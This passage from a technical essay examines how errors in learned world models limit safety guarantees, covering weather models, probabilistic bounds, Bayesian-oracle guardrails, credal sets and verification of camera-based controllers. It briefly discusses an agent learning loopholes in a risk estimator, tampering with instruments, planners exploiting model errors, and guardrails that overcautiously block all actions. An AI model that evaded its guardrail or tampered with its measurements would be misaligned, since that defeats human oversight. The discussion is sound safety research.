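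These factors can reduce the contraction rate to zero or below. For a simulated rope with 22 state variables, the published constants reduce it from 0.0625 to about 0.02. For a quadrotor with six state variables, they reduce it from 0.09 to about −0.06, so the guaranteed tube widens, doubling in about 12 time units. The tube is still narrow enough to be useful for short plans, but not over an unlimited horizon.

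The system stayed inside its tube in all 125 test runs (50 with a car, 65 with the quadrotor and 10 with the rope). When Chou and colleagues instead used the average training error as the error bound everywhere in the trusted region, the system left its tube in 6 of the 50 car runs, 14 of the 65 quadrotor runs and all 10 rope runs. Using the largest training error made the bound too large in some places and too small in others. The planner found no path in 19 of the car problems and all 65 quadrotor problems, but the rope still left its tube in 6 runs.

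The proof assumes that some controller can stabilise the true system around the planned motions, and that K is a valid limit throughout the trusted region. K describes the machine itself, whereas the other constants describe learned functions, which a computer can sample as often as needed without new measurements. The method estimates K as Knuth and colleagues did, so it can also miss narrow bumps. The tests again used equations and a physics simulator as the "true" systems, and the training data contained no noise.

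### Time and dimension together

The Grönwall bound determines how small the model error has to be, and the previous section's grid count gives the number of samples needed to guarantee it. For a horizon T and a margin m, the error must satisfy

e ≤ mL/(exp(LT) − 1).

If the model fits every sample perfectly and its error has Lipschitz constant K, guaranteeing e over a unit cube with d variables takes about (K/2e)ᵈ samples. Substituting the largest permitted e gives

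(K(exp(LT) − 1)/2mL)ᵈ,

which grows like exp(dLT). The horizon and the number of variables multiply each other in the exponent. The table shows the approximate count for L = 2, K = 1 and m = 0.1.

| State variables | T = 1 | T = 3 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 1 million | 3 billion |
| 6 | 17 million | 10¹⁸ | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| 12 | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10³⁶ | 8 × 10⁵⁶ |

Each extra unit of time multiplies the count by about 55 for two variables and by about 26 billion for twelve.

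This worst case assumes that the engineer knows only the error's Lipschitz constant and that the guarantee has to cover the whole cube. It also assumes that the system stretches differences at the full rate L for the entire horizon, and that the error keeps pushing in the direction that stretches. Under these assumptions, the count can't be reduced by much. The fooling function from the previous section is zero only at the samples, so a trajectory that passes between them can meet an error close to e for most of its length.

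Sampling only near one planned path doesn't help by itself. The earlier example needed just 17 samples, but it assumed that the state stays within 0.02 of the path. In an expanding system, the tube around the path eventually becomes as wide as the margin, while the samples must be about e/K apart to keep the error below e. If differences expand in every direction, the number of samples needed to fill the wide end of the tube again grows like exp(dLT).

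If the system contracts at rate c, the tube's radius never exceeds e/c, however much time passes. Each sample covers a radius of e/K, so if K is smaller than c, a single row of samples along the path covers the tube, regardless of the number of variables. The same condition keeps the guaranteed contraction rate, c − K, positive. A feedback controller that meets this condition limits the mismatch and keeps the system where the data are. An uncontrolled system that expands has neither benefit.

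### Weather prediction as a test

The atmosphere is such a system, and weather forecasts show how well these estimates hold in practice. AI weather models are neural networks that take the global state of the atmosphere and predict its state at a later time, usually 6 to 24 hours ahead. Repeating this step gives a longer forecast. The models are trained on about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model.

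AI weather models trained on 40 years of data now rival the best physics-based ones, though forecasters once expected this approach to fail. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that weather forecasting would need 10³⁰ years of data. The estimate assumed that a forecaster searches the records for a past state close to today's and uses what followed as the forecast, a method that needs exponentially more records as the number of variables grows.

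Hassanzadeh and colleagues give several reasons. The networks fit a smooth function instead of copying the nearest past case, and they can apply what happened in one region to another. The old estimate may also have assumed too many effective dimensions. The researchers mainly propose that the training data leave out the fast, small-scale motions through which errors grow fastest, such as those inside individual storm clouds.

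The two-scale Lorenz 96 system is a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables coupled to 256 fast ones. In the full system, errors in the slow variables grow as fast as errors in the fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, had an error-growth exponent about 8 times too small, yet it forecast those variables about 7 times more accurately than a network trained on the full system. It had learned the average effect of the fast variables without their sensitivity to small errors. The published versions of Pangu-Weather, an AI weather model, use different step lengths and behave similarly. With 24-hour steps, small errors grew slowly and forecasts were useful for 9.3 days. With 1-hour steps, small errors grew rapidly and forecasts were useful for only 2 days.

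So the worst-case count is a poor guide to how much data a good forecast needs. But forecast skill does not provide a guarantee, because it is an average over many days, and none of these models comes with an upper limit on its error for a particular day.

Because of this slow growth, a model's own sensitivity can also give a misleading estimate of the forecast horizon. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, started a physics-based model and six AI models from states that differed by a thousandth of today's typical uncertainty. In the most detailed version of the physics-based model, the energy of the differences grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, then doubled roughly once a day. With a constant doubling time of one day, each tenfold cut in the starting error would extend the horizon by 3.3 days. But in the physics-based model,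 smaller errors grow faster, as if L rose without limit. Reducing the starting error below a tenth of today's level therefore extended the horizon less and less, and it levelled off at about 12 to 13 days.

None of the AI models reproduced this in a physically consistent way. Pangu-Weather and Aurora had no rapid early growth, which would imply that better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. GraphCast and some others had a limit, but it came from numerical noise, and in two models the noise disappeared when they ran on a different type of processor. Selz and Craig found no sign that these flaws harm everyday forecasts, whose starting errors are much larger. But an engineer who estimated L by perturbing one of these models and applied that L to the atmosphere would get a horizon that is far too long. The Grönwall bound can use the model's own L only with a valid e, and here e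 would have to include every effect of the missing small-scale motions on the large ones.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, question whether the two-week limit is real. They took 732 GraphCast forecasts for 2020 and adjusted each starting state so that the forecast better matched the weather that followed. The adjustments were about as large as the usual uncertainty in the starting state. They cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and a subset of forecasts adjusted over a longer window remained useful for 27.5 days. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may affect the large scales only weakly. But some of the adjustments probably compensate for GraphCast's own errors. At four days they reduced GraphCast's error by 62%, but Pangu-Weather's by only 21% when it started from the same states. The results are weak evidence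 about the atmosphere, and forecasters can't make these adjustments until the weather has happened.

A model can contain a path close to the true one even when the path from the measured starting state drifts away. Mathematicians call this shadowing. In the earlier example with dx/dt = 2x and dz/dt = 2z + 0.01, a model that starts 0.005 below the true state stays 0.005 below it forever. A verifier that extends its range of starting states by 0.005 would therefore cover the true path. But the system stretches that extra 0.005 to 110 by t = 5, so the reachable set grows by as much as the mismatch bound did. Shadowing helps only when something else keeps the reachable set from growing indefinitely.

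### Losing the trajectory but keeping the property

Many chaotic systems keep their state within a bounded region even as nearby states separate. In the Lorenz system, the three-variable convection model from Park and colleagues' experiments, the distance between nearby states grows by a factor of about 2.5 per time unit. With a model error of 0.01, a forecast from the same starting state can become useless for locating the true state within about ten time units. But with the standard constants, the Lorenz vector field points inward at a speed of at least 19 everywhere on the sphere of radius 50 around (0, 0, 38), so a state that starts inside the sphere stays there.

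This gives a safety proof that doesn't depend on the trajectory. If a model's vector field points inward at a speed of at least s on the boundary of a region, and the model error there is less than s, the true field points inward too, so a system that starts inside can never leave. The proof holds for all time and doesn't use an error bound that grows exponentially. For the Lorenz system, it would still hold with an error on the sphere as large as 18, nearly two thousand times the 0.01 that ruined the forecast.

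The argument works for specifications about which states a system may enter, such as a requirement that a vessel stay below 80 degrees, regardless of when its temperature peaks. It fails when safety depends on timing. Two trains that share a single track may each keep to their permitted speeds and stations and still collide if one runs a few minutes later than the model predicted. The argument also requires the error bound to hold on the boundary, where data are often scarce, though a crude bound can be enough if the flow there is strongly inward.

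Without such a proof, a model can get long-run properties wrong as well as the trajectory. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine AI weather models for a simulated year, far beyond the point where any could predict the weather on a given day. Some stayed stable and produced distinct weather from each starting state. In others, values blew up, drifted slowly, or lost their seasonal cycle. The unstable models amplified fine-scale fluctuations, while the stable ones damped noise added to their inputs.

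Even a stable model with the right averages may get the dangerous states wrong. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that AI models trained on coarse data can closely reproduce key climate statistics, but that AI weather models predict poorly when extremes are more severe than any in their training data. A model could match average rainfall and its seasonal pattern for decades and still underestimate the storm that overtops a flood barrier.

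## Whether probabilistic guarantees avoid the problem

A guarantee for an AI system could bound the probability of harm without predicting the system's exact trajectory. Engineers take this approach with flood barriers when they estimate how often the water will rise above a given height and build for a probability of overtopping that people accept. Dalrymple and colleagues' scale allows for this, since its level 9 requires a bound on the probability of failure. With such a bound, model errors add up over time instead of multiplying, but they have to be extremely small to begin with.

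### How one-step errors add up

The total variation distance between two probability distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A.

Suppose a relief valve opens fully 97% of the time, sticks halfway 2% of the time and stays shut 1% of the time. If a model gives these outcomes probabilities of 98%, 2% and 0%, the total variation distance is 0.01, which is the largest difference between the true and modeled probabilities of any event.

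In this section, e is an upper limit on this distance between the true next-state distribution and the model's, at every state and action. To see what it implies over H steps, imagine running the true system and the model side by side under the same policy. Two distributions at distance e share at least 1 − e of their probability, so we can draw the two next states in such a way that they coincide with probability at least 1 − e. If they coincide, both systems are in the same state and the argument applies again. The two paths are therefore identical for all H steps with probability at least (1 − e)ᴴ. An event can differ in probability only because of runs where the paths part, so for any event A over the H steps,

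|P(A in the world) − P(A in the model)| ≤ 1 − (1 − e)ᴴ ≤ He.

This gives a precise meaning to the ε in Dalrymple and colleagues' simple formula, the chance per step that the model is wrong.

Reinforcement learning researchers use a related result, the simulation lemma, to bound the error in a policy's expected reward. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) improves that bound by tracking the shared probability as above. Its two-state example also shows that the bound on A is the best possible. In the example, the true system never leaves its state, while the model leaves with probability e at each step and never returns, so after H steps the model has left with probability exactly 1 − (1 − e)ᴴ. With e = 0.01 and H = 100, this is 63%, compared with 100% for H × e, but for small errors the two are almost equal.

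The probabilistic bound grows at most linearly, whereas the worst-case bound on a trajectory grows exponentially. Chaos doesn't change this, because a run counts as a failure once the paths separate, however far apart they end up.

But total variation can treat a tiny error as the largest possible one. If a deterministic system goes to 70.00 degrees and a deterministic model predicts 70.01, the distance between the two distributions is 1, the maximum. An ordinary neural ODE with a tiny error therefore has e = 1, and the bound is useless. The distance can be much smaller when the transitions are random. If both next states have normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and their means differ by a small amount δ, the distance is about 0.4δ/σ. With σ at 0.1 degrees, an error of 0.01 degrees gives an e of 0.04, and H × e reaches 1 at H = 25 steps. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based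 Reinforcement Learning* (2018) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Small shifts then count as small errors, but the bound again contains powers of the Lipschitz constant.

The error also grows faster with the horizon if the specification limits total harm instead of the chance of any harm. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the error in accumulated reward grows with the square of the horizon. An error at an early step can affect all later ones, so the expected number of harmful steps can be wrong by about H²e/2.

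### The price of one in a million

Suppose people will accept a one-in-a-million chance of harm over 10,000 steps, and a verifier has proved that harm is impossible in the model. The chance of harm in the world is within that limit if 10,000e is at most 10⁻⁶, so e can be at most 10⁻¹⁰. For the noisy vessel, the model's mean prediction would have to be accurate to within 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ degrees.

Testing can't realistically establish such a number, even for one state, one action and one known kind of event that the model rules out, such as the valve staying shut. If the event's true probability is p, the chance of not seeing it in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. By this "rule of three", after n trials without the event, we can be 95% confident that p is below 3/n. Showing with that confidence that p is below 10⁻¹⁰ would take 30 billion trials without the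 event.

| Accepted probability of harm | Steps | Largest one-step error | Clean trials needed | Time at one trial per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 8 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 1 year |
| 1 in a million | 10,000 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 30 billion | 950 years |

The first row is feasible for many machines, at least for a few states and events. In the last row, the model no longer saves any testing. An engineer could skip the model and use the same 30 billion steps to run the real system 3 million times, for 10,000 steps each. If no run ended in harm, this would bound the probability of every kind of harm under the policy tested, whereas the trials in the table cover only one event at one state. So a model is worth having only if the bound on its error comes from something other than counting failures.

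Software engineers have known about this problem for decades. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software required to have at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing in a 10-hour mission. Software that just met this requirement would run for about 10¹⁰ hours between failures on average. A tester running one copy would expect to wait over a million years for the first failure, or about 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

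Butler and Finelli also examined ways to estimate the failure rate with less testing. Programmers can record how the rate falls as they remove bugs, then extrapolate the trend. For one program, the trend implied that 23 fixes would be enough, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. Running tests faster than real time helps if the system seldom has to act. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a program that handles ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, while one that handles a single input a day needs 1.3 years. Physical trials usually can't run faster than real time.

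Redundancy looks more promising. Three teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion. But independence is hard to show. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independence implies roughly 10⁻¹⁰ joint failures per hour. If the true rate were 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher, a century of testing would probably still show no joint failure. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence predicts. Such experiments can show that a reliability model is wrong, but not that it is right for ultra-reliable software.

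Later work hasn't removed the limit. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing. Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

Butler and Finelli do accept independence for hardware faults in processors with separate housings and power supplies, although they say that no one can prove or test it. An argument about how the system works can similarly justify a very small e for a world model. For example, the physics of thermal noise can justify a tiny probability for a large fluctuation that no one has recorded, but it doesn't give the probability that a technician leaves the valve disconnected.

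### Average error and optimised policies

The bound requires e to hold at every state and action, but a test score is an average over recorded data. Suppose a model is perfect except in one situation, where it misses a fault that always occurs, and that situation makes up one in ten billion recorded states. The average error is 10⁻¹⁰, which appears to meet the requirement, but a policy that enters the situation on every run will encounter the fault every time.

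Two versions of the simulation lemma relax the requirement somewhat. The version in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages the error over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model. The version in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* averages it over the training data but adds a term for how far the policy departs from the one that collected the data. Both help with a policy that mostly repeats what the training data contain. If the policy visits no situation more than 100 times as often as it appears in the data, its average error is at most 100 times the average on the data.

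An optimised policy is much less likely to satisfy this condition. Suppose a planner has 1,000 candidate plans, each with a true 1% chance of harm, and may use only plans with a predicted chance below 0.1%. The model is right about 995 of them and wrongly predicts no harm for the other five. Its average error across all the plans is only 0.005 percentage points. But only those five plans pass, so any plan the planner uses has ten times the permitted chance of harm. This can happen even if the planner has no information about the model's errors, because searching for plans with low predicted harm is enough to find them.

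The planner that kept driving Aguilar Martín's cart into a wall missing from its model is a physical example of this problem. Searching more candidate plans makes it worse, because the model gets more of them wrong.

Engineers can run fresh tests on a plan after the planner has selected it. This is valid, but the number of trials again follows the rule of three, and each new plan needs its own tests. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr's result as evidence that better analysis of the bound won't help much. It proposes training the model with a minimax objective, which minimises a worst case instead of an average. This should remove errors that a planner would otherwise exploit, but it can't show that none remain, because the search for bad policies may have missed one.

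### A cautious choice among hypotheses

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, check each proposed action against many hypotheses about the world instead of a single model. They compare this to a committee whose members each hold a theory that fits the available data. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. A majority vote can be wrong about the danger of an action, but the highest estimate of harm from any member can't be too low, because it is at least as high as the correct member's.

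A Bayesian measures how plausible each hypothesis is by multiplying its prior probability by the probability it gave to the observed data, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. These are the posterior probabilities. Suppose three hypotheses about a vessel have posteriors of 90%, 9% and 1%, and predict that an action causes a leak with probability 0.1%, 1% and 30%, respectively. The average weighted by the posteriors is about 0.5%. A cautious rule that uses the highest prediction gives 30% if it keeps all three hypotheses, and 1% if it drops the least plausible one.

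Bengio and colleagues' rule ranks the hypotheses by posterior. It keeps a hypothesis if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it. Their theorem states that if

α < δ × (prior probability of the true hypothesis),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest estimate among the hypotheses kept. This holds at all times and for all actions.

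The proof works because the true hypothesis generates the data, so the data tend to favour it. On average, 1/(posterior of the true hypothesis) never increases from one observation to the next. Because this quantity is also positive, the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20. More generally, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis's posterior never falls below δ times its prior, and the rule never drops it.

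A simpler rule takes the hypothesis with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. This eventually works if observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution. But the theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed, and an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns doesn't produce such data.

Because the main theorem covers all actions at once, a planner can search through any number of them without invalidating the bound, which is a considerable advantage over an average test score. But the theorem assumes exact posteriors, which usually take far too much computation to calculate, so a neural network would have to estimate them. Bengio and colleagues say it is an open problem how to ensure that the agent proposing actions hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

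The theorem doesn't make rare events easier to rule out either. Suppose one hypothesis predicts that a fault never occurs, another gives it a probability just above 10⁻¹⁰ per step, and the two have equal priors. For a one-in-a-million guarantee, δ can be at most 10⁻⁶, so α has to be below 5 × 10⁻⁷. The rule then drops the fault hypothesis only after about 145 billion clean trials, nearly five times as many as the rule of three requires. Giving the fault hypothesis a lower prior barely helps, because α has to fall with the prior for the guarantee to hold if that hypothesis is true.

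#### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm's average reward depends on ten hidden numbers, each 0 or 1, so there are 1,024 hypotheses, with equal priors. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, but if any single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. A guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated chance of causing an explosion is above a limit.

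Over 10,000 episodes for each setting, small values of α led to few explosions but also little reward, because the guardrail blocked almost every action. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the cautious rule did about as well as the ordinary weighted average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions. Even a guardrail with access to the true probabilities allowed many explosions when the limit was 10% per action, since 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

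In this experiment, the theorem applies only when α is below the prior of each hypothesis, about 0.001. At larger values, the estimates were still too high for most actions. For actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion, however, they were usually too low when α was large, an error concealed by averaging over all actions.

#### When the truth has no prior weight

The true hypothesis was always among the 1,024, so the experiment doesn't test the premise that it has a positive prior. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen when that premise fails, using the example of a fair coin. The only hypotheses with any prior weight are that the coin favours heads or that it favours tails to the same degree. The posterior never settles, and swings between near certainty in one hypothesis and in the other.

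Suppose a coin is fair, but the two hypotheses give tails a probability of 20% and 80%, and tails causes harm. If the hypotheses have equal priors, the 80% hypothesis has a posterior of about 0.4% once heads has come up four more times than tails. A rule with α at 1% then drops it and gives an upper bound of 20% on the chance of harm. The calculations are correct, but the bound is wrong because the true chance is 50%, and neither hypothesis assigns that probability.

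One could try to complete the list by including all computer programs and giving each k-bit program a prior of about 2⁻ᵏ. If some program describes the world correctly, it then has a positive prior. But if that program is 1,000 bits long and δ is 5%, α has to be smaller than 10⁻³⁰². A program that copies the true one up to today and then predicts that the next action will cause disaster might need 50 extra bits, so its posterior would be about 10⁻¹⁵ times that of the true program. The rule would still keep it, so the guardrail would block everything. Bengio and colleagues list this kind of overcaution as an open problem and suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour as a possible remedy.

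The cautious rule does help when the available data cannot separate two hypotheses. "Harm occurred" and "the instruments recorded harm" are different hypotheses about what the data mean, but they predict the same data as long as the instruments work. With a small enough α, the rule very probably keeps both. If tampering with the instruments counts as harm under the first hypothesis, the guardrail can block the first attempt. After a successful attempt, the data would favour the second hypothesis, which is wrong.

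#### From the posterior to the world

In 2026 a follow-up addressed the learned estimator. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a network trained to approximate the posterior, with no reward for what its predictions bring about. A network is dangerous in their sense if deploying it behind a guardrail would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set limit. They prove that

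P(training produces a dangerous network) ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous networks among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, and C limits how much training can increase that share.

They argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In one example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users only if the guardrail makes 100 errors for each of them. If each error has a 1% chance and the errors are independent, the chance that all 10,000 occur is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Butler and Finelli's objection applies to this number, since one flaw in a network could cause all the errors together. The theorem itself doesn't assume independence. But nobody can compute C or R directly, and the 2026 paper acknowledges that searching for dangerous networks can refute the claim that R is small but can't certify it.

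The theorem also measures harm by the exact posterior, not by what happens in the world. The paper treats whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards as a separate question, which its theorems don't settle. The theorem also assumes that many individually acceptable predictions don't add up to an unacceptable risk, so the number of steps matters here too. LawZero, the organisation developing the system, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

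### Sets of distributions

Dalrymple and colleagues' world model uses sets of distributions, so it does not have to give every hypothesis a probability. Statisticians call such a set a credal set if it is closed and convex, meaning that it includes its boundary and every weighted mixture of its members.

*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) uses the example of a robot whose chance of moving successfully to the next point is between 0.6 and 0.9. If each of two moves has its own unknown chance in this range, the probability that both succeed is between 0.36 and 0.81. A verifier can guarantee only the lower bound, 0.36. A Bayesian who treated all values in the range as equally likely, separately for each move, would get 0.56, because averaging lets high values offset low ones.

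Sets also allow a weaker premise, because a set can contain every distribution that satisfies a few conditions. The true distribution can then belong to the set even though no one has described the whole world. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents need this weaker premise. The world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex, so no manageable list of hypotheses can include a complete description of the world.

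The agent chooses the action with the best worst-case expected reward over its set. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent keeps track of the reward those histories would have contributed, so its later choices stay consistent with its original plan. In simple repeated choices with unknown odds, its worst-case shortfall from the best possible reward was smaller than that of standard agents. The tests used problems with no changing state, so they provide little evidence about how the agent would control a robot or a power grid.

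The worst case in the set limits the worst case in the world only if the set contains the true distribution, and the evidence that it does depends on how someone built the set. An engineer can count how often the robot's moves succeed. If 750 of 1,000 do, the chance of success is between about 0.72 and 0.78 with 95% confidence, provided that the chance stays constant and the moves are independent. This is good evidence for the range from 0.6 to 0.9, but much weaker evidence that a move can only succeed or fail. If the robot can also fall down a staircase, and every distribution in the set gives this a probability of zero, the worst case in the set doesn't include the fall.

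Another method considers all distributions within a fixed distance of the observed data, as *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) describes in its survey of such sets. This set allows for events that nobody has seen. But after a million observations, the measured frequency of an event with even odds can easily be off by 0.001, so the distance must be at least that large in total variation. Some distribution in the set then gives an unseen disaster a probability of about 0.001, a thousand times the one-in-a-million limit. A smaller set might permit a useful proof but would no longer reliably contain the true distribution. Even the larger set covers only the conditions present during data collection.

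Machine learning researchers often build the set of distributions from several trained models. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) attaches several small trainable add-ons to one fixed language model and forms the set from the spread of their predictions. The system commits to an answer only if no distribution in the set favours another. This is a sensible way to decide when to withhold an answer, but all the add-ons use the same underlying model and can share its mistakes.

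*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) notes that when a credal set is built from disagreement among models trained on the same data, the training procedure determines the set's width. The paper instead fits the set after training. It also notes that the usual decision rules for credal sets average over outcomes, so they can accept a severe risk even when it is known. The paper adds a separate parameter for the worst outcomes.

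Agreement between models is weak evidence because their errors can be correlated, as they were in Knight and Leveson's 27 programs. Any number of cart models trained on runs that never reached the wall would all predict a clear track. The set of models would therefore be too narrow near the wall, where they had no data.

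## Large learned world models whose states have no known meaning

Every error bound so far depends on subtracting a predicted state from a true one. That works for the vessel because the model's state is a temperature, which a thermometer can measure. The state of a model trained on video or text is usually a long list of internal numbers that the network computes, called a latent state or a code. Usually nobody knows which of the numbers, if any, stands for a temperature or a distance.

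Such a code has no fixed scale. Suppose a model turns each image into a code z, predicts the next code F(z) and decodes a code into an image D(z). A second model could multiply every code by 1,000, using 1,000F(z/1,000) to predict and D(z/1,000) to decode. It would produce the same images, but the distances between its codes would be 1,000 times larger. So an engineer can't interpret a mismatch of 0.1 between two codes without connecting the codes to something measurable. The transfer argument assumes this connection in its correspondence premise, which is that model states match states of the world.

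### A camera-based controller and an image generator

One way to keep physical states in the model is to learn only the camera. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this for a small aircraft that steers itself along a runway at 5 metres per second. Its state is two numbers, the distance p from the centre line and the heading error θ, and known equations describe how they change. A neural network estimates both from the image of a camera on the wing, and the controller sets the steering angle to

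φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

Verification requires specifying which images the network might receive in each state, but nobody can define, pixel by pixel, the set of all images that look like a runway. Katz and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a generator, to produce these images from p, θ and two latent variables. The latent variables account for whatever varies at a fixed state, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Joining the generator to the controller gives a network with four inputs, compared with 128 for the controller alone, one for each pixel of an 8-by-16 greyscale image.

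The training data were 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from a 200-metre stretch of one runway. Most verification tools could handle only simple networks, so the researchers first trained an elaborate generator and then a simpler one to copy it.

They divided the state space into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounded the steering angles that the controller could choose for any state in the cell and any permitted values of the latent variables. They then used the equations of motion to find the cells the aircraft could reach next. By following these links, they proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it, provided that the heading error is reasonably small. If the heading error starts within 10 degrees, the reachable set shrinks to a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. The inconclusive cells on the runway were near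 its edges with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no time to turn.

The guarantee holds for every starting state in the stated range and every sequence of images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues state explicitly that it covers only the generator's images.

### The real images that the theorem leaves out

Taken literally, the theorem covers almost no real images. The generator has four inputs, so its images form at most a four-dimensional surface in the 128-dimensional space of possible images. This surface has zero volume, so slight pixel noise will almost always move a real image off it.

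Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image that the generator can produce for the same state. They didn't expect exact matches, so they defined recall as the share of training images within a chosen distance. In the worst match for the generator they used, the runway's edge line was at a slightly different angle than in the training image.

A small distance between real and generated images is useful if the controller's output changes little between similar images. Suppose every real image is within r of a generated image for the same state, and L is a Lipschitz constant for the step from image to steering angle. The real steering angle is then within Lr of one that the verifier considered, so widening each cell's range of angles by Lr would extend the proof to real images. Engineers can bound L from the network's weights. But the bound r is the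 error premise again, with the error measured in pixels, and it has to hold for every image the camera will ever take. The recall figures describe only the training set.

Many real images are probably far from the surface, such as images of the same runway in rain, at dusk, or with another aircraft parked on it. Katz and colleagues list other weather and times of day as future work.

The researchers also narrowed the range of each latent variable from ±1 to ±0.8 to exclude images with visible artefacts, which the generator produced when the variables were near their limits. This removed 36% of the possible combinations and barely changed recall. Dropping images that no camera would take is sensible, but the latent variables have no units, so nobody can tell which real runway conditions the narrower range includes.

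### Larger systems and latent variables with units

Later work made the verification much more powerful, but the guarantee is still about the same thing. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, joined the equations of motion to the two networks so that the verifier could track which steering angle goes with which state. They also analysed two time steps together. The region where the taxiing aircraft ends up shrank from 661 cells to 240.

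The second case was a car that must brake for a stopped vehicle, making 20 decisions per second. Analysing one step at a time proved none of the 10,000 cells safe, even those where the car was far away and almost stationary. After each step, the verifier rounds the reachable set outwards to whole cells, so in the analysis the car moves forward by a cell at each step until it hits the obstacle. Analysing three steps together proved 2,669 cells safe. Simulations found crashes from 3,463 others, and 3,868 remained undecided. Reducing the rate to five decisions per second produced slightly more crashes, but it left only 3.5% of the cells undecided because the verifier rounded less often.

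Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, settled all 3,868 undecided cells in about 1,030 GPU hours. All but one were safe, at least for images from the generator.

For a colour version of the problem, the researchers replaced the generator with one whose latent variables are physical quantities, such as lighting. The simulator recorded these quantities for each training image. An engineer can compare the range in the theorem with conditions on a real road, which was impossible with the earlier range of ±0.8. The new generator also matched unseen images better than an older one with 130 times as many parameters, scoring 0.82 against 0.49 on a measure of structural similarity where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers settled over 80% of the cells in 550 hours using the new generator.

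This improves correspondence, but only for the conditions someone thought to name. Mud on the lens, for example, would need its own variable. Akinwande and colleagues also state that no formal guarantee relates their generator to the camera it replaces, and they trained and tested it on simulated images.

The need for a proof can also favour a worse controller. In a test limited to about 10 hours of computation, they verified 120 cells for a car with a small convolutional network, but only 10 for a car with the larger attention-based network from the original benchmark. The larger network's distance estimates were more than twice as accurate.

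Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, removed the latent variables. They argue that because these variables have no physical meaning, engineers have to give them wide ranges, so the verifier considers images that the camera would never produce. Their generator draws one image for each state, and the resulting bounds on a safety score were 1.9 to 69 times narrower. But the theorem covers only one appearance of each scene, with no change in lighting. *Bridging Dimensions* (2023) also assumes that each state produces one image, and derives a guarantee with statistical confidence.

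Geng and colleagues also have a better way to measure the generator's error. They train the generator to produce images that both look right and lead the controller to the same action as the real image. In one benchmark, a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. Training on the action as well made the images slightly less accurate, but it cut the average gap between trajectories under generated and real images from 3.05% of the state range to 0.07%. Pixel error was therefore a poor guide to the error that matters for safety. On a braking system, the gap was still 4.45%. These figures are averages over 20 starting states, not bounds, and the "real" images again came from simulators. A generator tuned to one controller may also be wrong for another.

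### Taxi routes and the implied street map

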